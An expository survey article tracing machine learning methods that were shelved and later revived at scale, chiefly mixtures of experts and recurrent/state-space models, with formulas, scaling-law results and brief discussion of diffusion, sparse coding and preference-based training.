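# Machine learning techniques shelved for years and later revived at scale

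## What counts as a shelved and revived method

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Several of its central methods are much older than the systems that made them famous. Most of the field overlooked or abandoned these methods after researchers proposed them, and leading laboratories revived them years later on far larger computers. Five such cases are documented well enough to study closely.

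| Method | First proposal | Quiet years | Revival | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts: a network with many sub-networks, of which today only a few run for each input | 1991 | 1990s to mid-2010s | 2017 | The largest open language models |
| Recurrent and state-space models: networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a fixed-size memory | Mid-1980s | 2017 to early 2020s | About 2023 | Language models that mix recurrent and attention layers |
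| Diffusion models: generators that start from noise and remove it step by step | 2015 | 2015 to 2019 | 2020 | Image and video generators |
| Sparse coding: describing each input with a few elements of a large learned dictionary | 1996 | 2010s | 2023 | Inspecting the inside of language models |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning: training from judgements about which of two behaviours is better | Early 2010s | Until 2017 | 2017 | Late training stages of chat models |

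The methods are now used together. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an October 2026 language model whose larger version is a mixture of experts, includes some state-space layers, and used human preferences for part of its training. Understanding what was revived in each case, and why it happened when it did, requires some basic technical background.

### The machinery in brief

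A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the output. The weights are the network's parameters, and the intermediate lists are its activations. A network with more parameters can learn more from its training data. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* (2026).

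Training starts with random weights. A number called the loss, L, measures how wrong the outputs are on known examples. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights, written together as θ, by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Training a large model takes many thousands of these steps. The procedure has trouble with all-or-nothing choices, because if a network runs one sub-network and skips another, the skipped one gets no gradient from that example and learns nothing from it.

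Nearly all the computation in a neural network is the multiplication of large matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built for video games, carry out thousands of such multiplications at once. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, which brought back mixtures of experts, that GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, or doing different things for different inputs. Fetching weights from memory also takes time, so engineers send many examples through the network together, in a batch, and use each fetched weight for all of them. A language model that writes word by word for a single user leaves the chip mostly idle, whereas a server can keep it busy by batching thousands of requests. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, use that contrast to explain Google's experiments with other ways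 of generating text. A method can therefore need few multiplications and still run slowly, because it splits the work into small pieces, as mixtures of experts did, or has to do it one step at a time, as recurrent networks did.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It equals exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the N tokens in that text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 30 means the model did as well, on average, as guessing evenly among 30 options. The news benchmark that Shazeer and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 793,471 words, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of 793,471. The best model published before theirs had reached 30.6.

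That model was a recurrent network, which computes its memory at step t from its memory at the step before, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current input. The steps have to run one after another, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time grows with the length of the text however many processors are free. The transformer, a design from 2017, uses attention instead of a running memory. It computes three lists of numbers for every position in the text, called a query, a key and a value. The output at position t is a weighted sum of the values up to that point, oₜ = Σ αₜᵢvᵢ, where the weight αₜᵢ is large if the query at t closely matches the key at i. No position needs the output of another within the same layer, so a GPU can process a whole text at once in training. But attention compares all pairs of positions, so it takes about a hundred times as much computation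 for a text ten times as long. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calls this quadratic growth "a prohibitive bottleneck" for very long texts.

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the errors of models of different sizes. A common form is L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. A laboratory can use such a formula to estimate how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. It can also compare how fast two methods improve with scale, which was hardly possible on the small computers of 1991.

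In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that a programmer normally has to define. Preference-based versions replace that definition with human comparisons. People pick the better of two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each output a score r. In the standard formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The function σ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. The agent then trains with the reward model's scores as its reward.

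Preference-based training became one of the main practical tools of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. Alignment also has ideas that few people now work on. Anyone who wants to revive one can cite the table above to argue that neglect is weak evidence against an idea. The strength of that argument depends first on what "neglect" and "revival" mean.

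### Applying the two words

A method is shelved when most of the field has stopped working on it or never took it up, though a few people may continue. It is revived when leading groups adopt it, usually in a modified form, and use it in important systems. Shelving describes researchers' attention, not the method's quality. One can judge whether a method was shelved in a given year by looking at what the best published systems for the task were made of. The better test of revival is whether the strongest or most widely used systems would need rebuilding if the method were removed, since a burst of papers is too weak a sign.

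Recurrent layers pass that check easily. The model card of *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, and 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention, which despite its name is a recurrent mechanism with a fixed-size memory. Mixtures of experts also pass. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes them as the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from its running cost.

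Mixtures of experts are a less obvious case of a shelved method. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that the approach had been "the subject of much research" since 1991, and they listed two decades of variants. It qualifies because the leading systems did not use it. The record-holding language model that they set out to beat had up to 151 million parameters in its recurrent layers and used all of them for every word.

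Diffusion is a borderline case on length, since five quiet years is not long for an idea that needed new engineering. It has also been revived for some uses and not others. *Pave-GRPO* (2026) counts diffusion among the dominant approaches for pictures and video. For text, Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, generates up to four times faster than an ordinary model on a suitable GPU. However, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag label it experimental, report lower output quality and recommend the standard Gemma 4 when quality matters most. By the definition above, text diffusion is under active study but has not been revived.

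Sparse coding fits least well. Its modern form, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a large one to find interpretable patterns. Leading groups did adopt the method, and Anthropic applied it to a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), but it is a tool for studying large models, which run just as well without it.

### Four situations that look alike from a distance

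Researchers may never have noticed a little-used method, or they may have tried and dropped it or replaced it with a rival. A minority may also still be working on it. People who defend an unpopular idea tend to treat these cases as the same, although each is different evidence about the idea's merits.

If a method was never noticed, its obscurity is not evidence against it, because nobody tested it. Of the five methods, diffusion comes closest to this case. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, working at Stanford and Berkeley, described it in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They released their code with the paper, so the idea was accessible, but few people built on it for some years.

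When a field tries a method and drops it, the result is evidence about the method and the conditions of the trial together. Neural networks as a whole went through such periods, known as winters. Among the five cases, the closest match is one strand of the work on mixtures of experts. In the early 2010s, several groups tried to switch parts of a network on and off for each input. Shazeer and colleagues judged that none had shown a large gain, and they blamed the circumstances, including a shortage of data. The earlier experiments had used image collections of at most 600,000 pictures, which they thought were too few to train even millions of parameters properly, let alone billions. Still, none of the five is a clean example of a method that the field tested, found wanting and abandoned. Scepticism has the strongest support when that happens, so we can learn least from these five about the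 methods it best applies to.

Recurrent networks are a clear example of displacement. They held the language-modelling record in 2016, but transformers then became the default. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) recounts that this happened because transformers could train in parallel. Losing to a rival shows that the rival was better for the tasks, text lengths and machines of the day, and the older method may become the better choice if those change. Sparse coding mostly belongs in this category too. In the 2010s it lost ground in image feature extraction to deep networks that learned their own features, though people in signal processing kept using it.

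A minority of researchers kept working on both mixtures of experts and preference-based reinforcement learning. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites preference-based work from 2012 and 2014, before the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that most later research starts from. Others can build on such work. When Shazeer and colleagues built their mixture-of-experts layer, they started from a 1994 formula for the router, the small learned part that chooses which experts handle an input. The idea of placing experts inside a deeper network came from a 2013 paper, whose conclusion had already mentioned running only some of them. Someone following this literature in 2014 would have had some basis for expecting a revival.

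### What exactly came back

The revived method is rarely the same as the original. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues divided a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks, called experts. Every expert normally ran on every input, so computation grew in proportion to the number of experts. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) finds three elements of that design in later systems: a router, a set of experts and a weighted sum of their outputs. Laboratories now value the method for a property added later, the ability to hold many experts while running only a few for each token. Kimi K3, for example, can hold 896 experts and run 16 of them per token.

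The revived form of sparse coding keeps the original equation but changes nearly everything else. Both versions look for a dictionary D and a short list of active elements z such that h ≈ Dz, where h is the input. The classical algorithms run a new search for z on every input, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one network that produces z in a single pass. Its inputs are activations, whereas earlier work used images or sound. In the 1990s the dictionary elements represented neurons and were used to explain images, but now they are used to explain the neurons of an artificial network.

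Today's image generators still use the 2015 principle of gradually destroying the structure in data and learning to reverse the process. Many have replaced the original training objective with flow matching, and most of the best ones run on a transformer, as *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports. In flow matching, a network learns which direction to move along straight paths from noise to data. Revived recurrent layers use a simpler, linear memory update that allows parallel training, and models seldom use them alone. The Qwen3.5 model family places one full-attention layer after every three recurrent layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers in such hybrids compute the query that the attention layers then use to look up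 earlier text.

Preference-based training has moved from agents that learned a task from scratch to language models that already write fluently. It is also used alongside other training methods. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3.5 Super* on human feedback and on tasks where a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed.

Each case is judged on how much of the working method was in the old paper and on what enabling condition later made the idea work. An enabling condition is something outside the original idea, such as hardware, data, a training technique or a new use. If the old paper contained most of what mattered and only the computers were missing, the case favours keeping shelved ideas alive. If the decisive step was a later invention, the case favours inventing new methods more than preserving old ones.

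Histories of the five methods can show what changed between shelving and revival, but several things usually changed at once. Controlled experiments that vary the hardware budget, the data or the training recipe separately can show which change was responsible. Citation records and priority disputes help to settle whether the people behind a revival had read the early papers or reinvented their ideas. Including methods that never returned guards against survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from successes. What critics of neural networks wrote before 2012 shows whether a dismissal that looks foolish now was reasonable then. Formal models of research choice deal with pursuit, the decision that an idea is worth working on whether or not it is true, and with how a community should divide its effort. Whether any of this evidence carries over to alignment depends first on whether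 alignment ideas resemble machine learning methods closely enough.

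## Mixtures of experts, from 1991 to today's largest language models

### The 1991 model and its small test

A single network trained on several subtasks tends to learn them slowly, because a weight change that helps with one often harms another. Jacobs and colleagues tried to avoid this interference by using several small networks, called experts, and a router, which they called a gating network. The router sends each training case to one or a few experts, and an error changes only the weights of those experts and of the router. Expert i receives the share pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is the router's score for it. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

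Earlier systems of this kind had compared the correct output d with a blend of the experts' outputs, Σ pᵢoᵢ. Each expert then learned to cancel the error that the others left, so many experts took part in every case. The 1991 paper used an error that scores each expert separately:

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

An expert adds a lot to the sum when its own output oᵢ is close to d. Gradient descent on E raises the shares of experts that do better than average, and early in training it adjusts the best-fitting expert fastest. Small initial differences therefore grow until the experts specialise.

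The 1991 test was to identify which of four vowels a speaker had said from two numbers, the lowest two resonant frequencies of the voice. Fifty speakers supplied the training data and 25 others the test data. Each expert could only separate vowels with a straight line across the plane of the two frequencies. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data on average, while single networks with about as many parameters needed 2,209 and 2,435. All of them classified 90% of the test vowels correctly, so the mixtures learned faster but were no more accurate. However, Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, reported better generalisation on many variations of a complex vowel task. In a modern rerun of the 1991 test, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, the mixture also had higher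 average test accuracy than a single network of equal size, but it did not train in half the time.

In every run of the 1991 test, all but two or three experts ended with a share of almost zero. This did no harm on such a small problem, but the same tendency later became the method's main failure.

In 1994 Jordan and Jacobs arranged the experts in a tree. In a two-level version, a top router assigns a weight to each group of experts for each input, and a second router in each group assigns weights to that group's members. An expert's weight in the final output is the product of its group's weight and its own weight within the group. They trained the tree by alternating between estimating how responsible each expert was for each example and refitting the experts accordingly. These results gave researchers at the time little reason to expect that the method would matter for very large networks.

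### From soft mixing to a hard choice

A softmax gives every expert a weight above zero, however small, so every expert has to run. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, note that a soft mixture requires the full computation even for experts whose weight is negligible. Its designer could use the same computation for one large network. The 2013 design that put experts inside a deeper network still used a soft mixture.

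To save computation, most of the weights have to be exactly zero, which brings back the problem that all-or-nothing choices block the gradient. Some groups in the early 2010s treated the router's choice as an action and trained it by reinforcement learning. Shazeer and colleagues found a way to use ordinary backpropagation:

H(x)ᵢ = (xW)ᵢ + εᵢ · softplus((xV)ᵢ)

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k))

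y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The first term of H is the 1994 router, which multiplies the input x by a table of learned weights W to get one score per expert. The second term adds noise. εᵢ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, V is another learned table that controls the amount of noise, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) keeps that amount positive. KeepTopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. The softmax turns those into weights of exactly zero, so only k experts Eᵢ have to run.

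The weights of the chosen experts still vary smoothly with their scores, so the router receives a gradient. This version needs k to be at least 2, because the softmax of a single remaining score is always 1, which gives the router no gradient. The output also jumps whenever one expert replaces another in the top k. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but saw no trouble from them in practice.

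In "Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017), the router tended to settle on the same few experts, because an expert that receives more examples improves sooner and so attracts still more. The paper adds two penalties to the loss to balance the experts. The first is w · CV(importance)², where an expert's importance is the sum of its router weights over a batch, w is a constant set by hand, and CV is the standard deviation across experts divided by the mean. This penalty is zero when all experts are equally important. But one expert could still get a few examples with large weights and another many with small ones, so the second penalty applies the same formula to load, the number of examples each expert receives. A count has no gradient, so the paper estimates load by summing, over the batch, the probability that the expert makes the top k under the router's random noise.

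In a test with 256 experts, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load when neither penalty was used, and perplexity was 39.8. With both penalties, the busiest expert received 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6. Either penalty alone gave nearly the same perplexity as both together.

### Five obstacles and their remedies

Shazeer and colleagues blamed five obstacles for the disappointing earlier attempts, and their own design has an answer to each.

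| Obstacle | Remedy in 2017 |
|---|---|
| GPUs are much slower at branching than at arithmetic | Each routing decision switches a whole sub-network on or off |
| Each expert sees only a small part of the batch | The system pools the batches of all devices, and all positions in the text, before the experts run |
| Connections between devices are slow compared with the chips | Experts stay on one device, only their inputs and outputs travel, and each expert does a lot of arithmetic per number sent |
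| Earlier schemes needed extra loss terms to keep most of the network switched off | A fixed k guarantees it, leaving only the two balance penalties |
| Image collections were too small to train very large networks | Training uses text, up to 100 billion words of it |

As an example of the batch problem, suppose a device processes 1,024 tokens at a time and the router picks 4 of 4,096 experts for each. That makes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 assignments, or one token per expert on average. The chip would then have to fetch all of an expert's weights, about a million in these experiments, to process a single token.

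Now suppose that 32 devices work together. Each keeps its own copy of the ordinary layers but stores only 128 of the experts, and the devices exchange tokens so that every expert receives its share of all 32 batches. Each expert now gets 4 × 1,024 × 32 / 4,096 = 32 tokens. In general, with k active experts out of n and d devices with b tokens each, an expert gets kbd/n tokens. This number stays constant if the number of devices grows in proportion to the number of experts.

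Slow connections between devices limit this exchange of tokens. For an expert with one hidden layer, the ratio of computation to data transferred equals the width of that layer, and on GPUs this ratio may need to be in the thousands. Shazeer and colleagues therefore gave their experts hidden layers with thousands of units.

The list is a diagnosis by people who had just succeeded, and they did not test each item by removing one remedy at a time. They measured the effects of the balance penalties and the amount of data, but their points about branching and bandwidth rest on engineering argument, although a good one. Fedus and colleagues add that networks with zeros scattered among their weights save arithmetic in theory but often save little time, because chips work best on solid blocks of numbers. Whole experts are such blocks, so the method benefited from suiting the available chips, an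 advantage that researchers call winning the hardware lottery.

The revival of mixtures of experts therefore depended on both outside developments and new methods. Large text collections and GPU clusters came from outside this line of research and helped make the revival possible. But researchers also had to invent selection methods that give some experts a weight of exactly zero, and reliable ways to balance the load among experts, which they did in the 2010s. Better computers alone would not have reduced the amount of computation the 1994 model required.

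### What the 2017 experiments found

The language model had two recurrent layers with a mixture-of-experts layer between them. In one series, every model used about 8 million multiplications per word, while the number of experts rose from 4 to 4,096. The largest model had 4.3 billion parameters in these layers and reached a perplexity of 34.1, 24% lower than that of models with equal computation and no unused experts.

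It also beat the best earlier model with 6% of the computation per word, but only when both had made ten passes through the data, at which point the earlier model scored 34.7. The earlier model reached its record of 30.6 after 100 passes. Another mixture, which used more computation than the first, beat that record by reaching 28.0 after ten passes, with slightly less computation per word than the earlier model. The first mixture's saving in GPU time was smaller than its saving in computation, partly because it kept each chip less busy. Ten passes took it 15 hours on 16 GPUs and the earlier model 59 hours on 32, so it used about 13% of the GPU time.

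On 100 billion words of news, perplexity fell from 47.0 for a model without a mixture to 28.9 for one with 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters. Doubling the number of experts, which brought the model to 137 billion parameters, raised perplexity to 29.2, still below the 29.7 of a 17-billion-parameter model. Shazeer and colleagues suggested that the largest model might activate too small a share of its parameters. They had also kept its batch at about 2.5 million words, so each expert received roughly 76 words per step.

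### A second quiet spell

Fedus and colleagues write that follow-up research on these results was "relatively dormant" because attention had moved to the new transformer. They date the revival to two Google systems, GShard in 2020 and Switch Transformer in 2021. Fedus and his colleagues Zoph and Dean took part in the history they describe, since Fedus and Zoph co-wrote the Switch Transformer paper and Dean co-wrote the 2017 paper.

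A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters. GShard and Switch replaced the feed-forward layers with sets of experts. The transformer suited this method better than a recurrent network had. Shazeer and colleagues had also wanted to put experts inside the recurrent step, but the network would then have had to process positions one at a time and could not have pooled them all into one batch.

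GShard reached 600 billion parameters and made large gains in translation. Switch used a single expert per token, which the 2017 team had thought too few for training a router. It trained four to seven times faster than comparable dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. However, a version with 1.6 trillion parameters did poorly when its designers trained it further on reasoning tasks. GLaM, a later Google model with 64 larger experts per layer, outperformed the dense model GPT-3 on tasks with at most one worked example, while using 49% less computation per token. By the end of 2021 the method clearly worked, but nobody knew whether its advantage would last as models grew.

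### A formula that predicted the end of the advantage

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models to find out. They combined six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, with up to 512 experts and three kinds of router. All the models trained on 130 billion tokens. Apart from a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula for the loss L is

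log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where N is the number of parameters that one token uses and E is the number of experts. The slope b + c log N describes how much additional experts help. The fitted b is negative, so more experts reduce the loss, but c is positive, so they reduce it less in larger models. Fits at each size show the same trend. With the best router, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% at 15 million active parameters and by about 1.3% at 1.3 billion.

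If the trend continues, the slope reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c), and beyond that size experts bring no benefit. The best router had b = −0.108 and c = 0.009, which puts the limit near 10¹² active parameters (937 billion with unrounded coefficients). This router was developed from the 2017 one, with an added procedure for spreading tokens evenly. The limit was 85 billion for a router trained by reinforcement learning and 83 billion for a fixed rule that assigned tokens by their number in the vocabulary. The reinforcement-learning router revived the early-2010s technique. It nearly matched the best method on small models but was sensitive to its settings.

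Clark and colleagues still urged faster adoption of the method. They warned that the limit depends heavily on the number of training tokens and would probably rise with more of them. An error in the second decimal place of b moves the limit by orders of magnitude. The largest models in the main experiment were also about 700 times smaller than the limit. They trained one further model, with 7 billion active parameters and a reinforcement-learning router, and it still clearly beat its dense counterpart. Even so, the formula gave a laboratory planning much larger models a reason to hesitate.

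### How the prediction was reversed

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, questioned two choices behind that result. Clark and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same amount of text and made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced.

Krajewski and colleagues described expert size with a number G, the granularity, which is the width of the original feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. With G = 8, a layer of 64 full-sized experts becomes one of 512 experts an eighth as wide, and each token goes to eight of them instead of one. The number of active parameters stays the same, but the router has many more combinations to choose from. After more than 100 training runs, they fitted the formula

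L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

This formula adds a term for granularity to the common form of a scaling law. N is now the total number of parameters, and the fitted constants are unrelated to those in the 2022 formula. Granularity affects only the part of the loss that depends on model size. With the fitted values a = 18.1 and g = 2.1, splitting the experts more finely can reduce that part by about a tenth at most.

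They then searched for the best model size, training length and granularity for each computing budget, including the computation used for routing. The mixture outperformed the dense model at every budget, and its advantage grew with the budget. A mixture trained with 10²⁰ operations matched a dense model trained with 20 times as many. At 10²⁵ operations the factor exceeded 40, but this figure is an extrapolation, as the 2022 limit had been, because the largest models they trained had 3.7 billion parameters. Very small experts can also slow training. In one small model, G = 16 took longer to reach a given loss than G = 8 because the added routing outweighed the gain.

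They attribute the earlier limit to undertraining. If models grow while the amount of text stays fixed, both kinds get too little training, and the mixture is affected more. Fedus and colleagues had already hinted at this in 2022, noting that Chinchilla, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2017 results show a similar pattern. After 10 billion words, the 137-billion-parameter model scored worse than a 4-billion-parameter one, at 39.8 against 38.9 (lower is better). After 100 billion words it scored better, at 29.2 against 30.9.

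In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They also found that the advantage of mixtures over dense models grows with the computing budget, the opposite of what the 2022 formula implied. To test their own formula, they trained a mixture with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens. It matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with less than a seventh of the computation. This saving is well below the twentyfold or more on the 2024 curve, but the two studies used different designs and baselines.

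### Current designs and a new data problem

Designs with many small experts are now common. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) list the structure of several recent models in *Uncovering Intra-Expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*. The largest of these, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion of them for each token. The router chooses 10 of 512 experts in each layer, and a shared expert also runs for every token.

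The exact design seems to matter less as models grow. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 models and found that the range of designs with nearly the best loss widens with the computing budget. Engineers of large models therefore have some freedom to choose designs that suit their hardware. But the balance problem of 2017 remains. Park and colleagues identify unused and overloaded experts as the main barriers to activating an even smaller part of a model.

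Data has also become a constraint again. Laboratories are running short of new human-written text and often train on the same text several times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense models and mixtures while holding the total number of training tokens fixed and varying how many were unique. Dense models began to get worse when trained on each text eight times, and mixtures when trained on it four times. Mixtures still outperformed dense models at up to 16 repetitions but did worse at 32. The damage depended on total rather than active parameters, so the inactive parameters that let a mixture grow with little extra compute also give it more room to memorise. The largest model tested had 8.5 billion parameters, and nobody has shown where the thresholds lie for a model fifty times that size.

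Jha and colleagues traced part of the problem to the router, whose choices settled early. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens already had the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore kept seeing nearly the same small share of the text. Dropout, an old technique that sets random parts of the network to zero during training, helped considerably without making the router more flexible, which suggests that the overfitting is mainly in what the experts learn. With strong dropout, mixtures beat dense models even at 64 repetitions, but no technique made repeated text as useful as new text.

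## Recurrent and state-space models after the transformer

### Gates and the limits of a running memory

Mixtures of experts were revived as part of the transformer, which had replaced recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network updates its memory as hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ), where W and U are tables of learned weights and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Backpropagation runs back through every step, multiplying the gradient by W each time. Over a long text the gradient tends to shrink towards zero or explode, so the network fails to learn connections between distant words.

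The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, eased this problem with gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control what enters and leaves the memory:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory cₜ₋₁ is kept, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new candidate c̃ₜ is added, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. Where fₜ is close to 1, the memory and the gradient both pass through a step almost unchanged. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014 uses one gate zₜ to set the proportions of the old state and the new candidate: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ.

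Both designs compute their gates from the current input and hₜ₋₁, so each step must still wait for the one before. This was one reason transformers displaced recurrent networks after 2017. The other was that a recurrent network's memory has a fixed size. An attention layer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model with 7 billion parameters, one full attention layer holds 512 megabytes after about 32,000 tokens, while a modern recurrent layer of similar width holds about 1 megabyte. The small memory makes a recurrent layer efficient to run, but it cannot hold an exact record of a long text.

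### How a linear update allows parallel training

Researchers found a way to avoid waiting for each step to finish before starting the next. Suppose the memory follows vₜ = aₜvₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where aₜ and bₜ depend on the input but not on the memory. If a is 0.5 at every step, b is 1, 2, 3, 4, and v starts at 0, computing one step at a time gives v = 1, 2.5, 4.25, 6.125.

Each step is a rule of the form "multiply by a, then add b", and two such rules in a row make a third rule of the same form:

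(a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) = (a₁a₂, a₂b₁ + b₂)

In the first round, one processor merges steps 1 and 2 into (0.25, 2.5) while another merges steps 3 and 4 into (0.25, 5.5). In the second round, one processor combines these results to get the fourth value, 0.25 × 2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125, while another can compute the third, 0.5 × 2.5 + 3 = 4.25. The four steps take two rounds instead of four, and a sequence of 4,096 steps takes about 12.

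This procedure, the parallel scan, works because the grouping of the steps does not affect the result. It fails for the LSTM and the GRU because their gates, which correspond to aₜ, cannot be computed until the previous memory is known. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* traces the algorithm to Blelloch in 1990 and credits Martin and Cundy with applying it to recurrent networks in 2018. Many current models use a variant that suits GPUs better. They split the text into chunks, process each chunk with large matrix multiplications, and pass the memory sequentially only between chunks.

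### From S4 to Gated DeltaNet

State-space models derive the linear update from control engineering, which describes a continuously changing system by dh/dt = Ah + Bx, with output y = Cᵀh. Text comes in separate tokens, so the model moves forward in steps of length Δ. Mamba's version is hₜ = e^(ΔA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔBxₜ, which is the update above with a = e^(ΔA) and b = ΔBxₜ. Successive models differ mainly in the factor that multiplies the old memory, hₜ₋₁.

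| Model | Multiplier of the old memory |
|---|---|
| S4 (2021) | A fixed matrix, the same for every token |
| Mamba (2023) | A list of numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token |
| Mamba-2 (2024) | A single such number for the whole memory |
| Gated DeltaNet (2025) | A number between 0 and 1, times a matrix that erases the old entry for the current key |
| Mamba-3 (2026) | A number between 0 and 1, times a rotation, both dependent on the current token |

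S4 used a fixed multiplier, so it could not keep one word and drop the next. Mamba computes Δ, B and C from the current token, which restores much of what the LSTM's gates did. A large Δ makes the old state decay faster and gives the new token more weight.

Gated DeltaNet comes from a different simplification, linear attention. If one removes the softmax from attention, the output at position t is Σ(qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ, which equals (Σvᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ. The part in brackets is a running sum, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, so the layer is a recurrent network whose memory is a matrix (an idea with an older ancestry in "fast weight" networks and a priority dispute to go with it). In a plain sum, entries with similar keys pile up and blur one another. Gated DeltaNet clears space first:

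Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The factor αₜ shrinks the whole memory. The expression in brackets removes a fraction βₜ of what the memory holds under the key kₜ, and the last term writes the new value there.

The linear update limits what a network can compute, as the parity problem shows. To tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a network has to flip its memory at each 1, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do that. A one-layer LSTM can solve the problem. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3, which can rotate its memory by half a turn at each 1, scored 100%. Merrill and colleagues get a similar effect in Gated DeltaNet by doubling βₜ, so that the multiplier can reach −1. The early linear models gave up an ability of the 1997 LSTM for speed, and later ones recovered part of it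 while keeping the update linear.

### The old networks with a few parts removed

If linearity was all that the older designs lacked, a small repair should make them competitive. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) tried this repair on the GRU and the LSTM. Its first change was to compute every gate from the current input alone, which makes the update linear in the memory and leaves the GRU's second gate, the reset gate, with nothing to do. The tanh functions went next, since they were there to stabilise a feedback loop that no longer existed. What remains of the GRU is the minGRU:

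hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ, with zₜ = σ(Linear(xₜ)) and h̃ₜ = Linear(xₜ)

Linear stands for a weighted sum of the inputs. The minLSTM also drops the LSTM's output gate and separate cell memory. When the memory is the same size as the input, the minGRU has about a third of the GRU's parameters.

On sequences of 512 steps, the minGRU completed a training step 175 times faster than the GRU, and the minLSTM 235 times faster than the LSTM. At 4,096 steps, they were 1,324 and 1,361 times faster. The simplified networks needed about 88% more memory than the originals. All the versions were written in plain PyTorch, and the highly optimised GRU and LSTM routines that most people used would have narrowed the gap.

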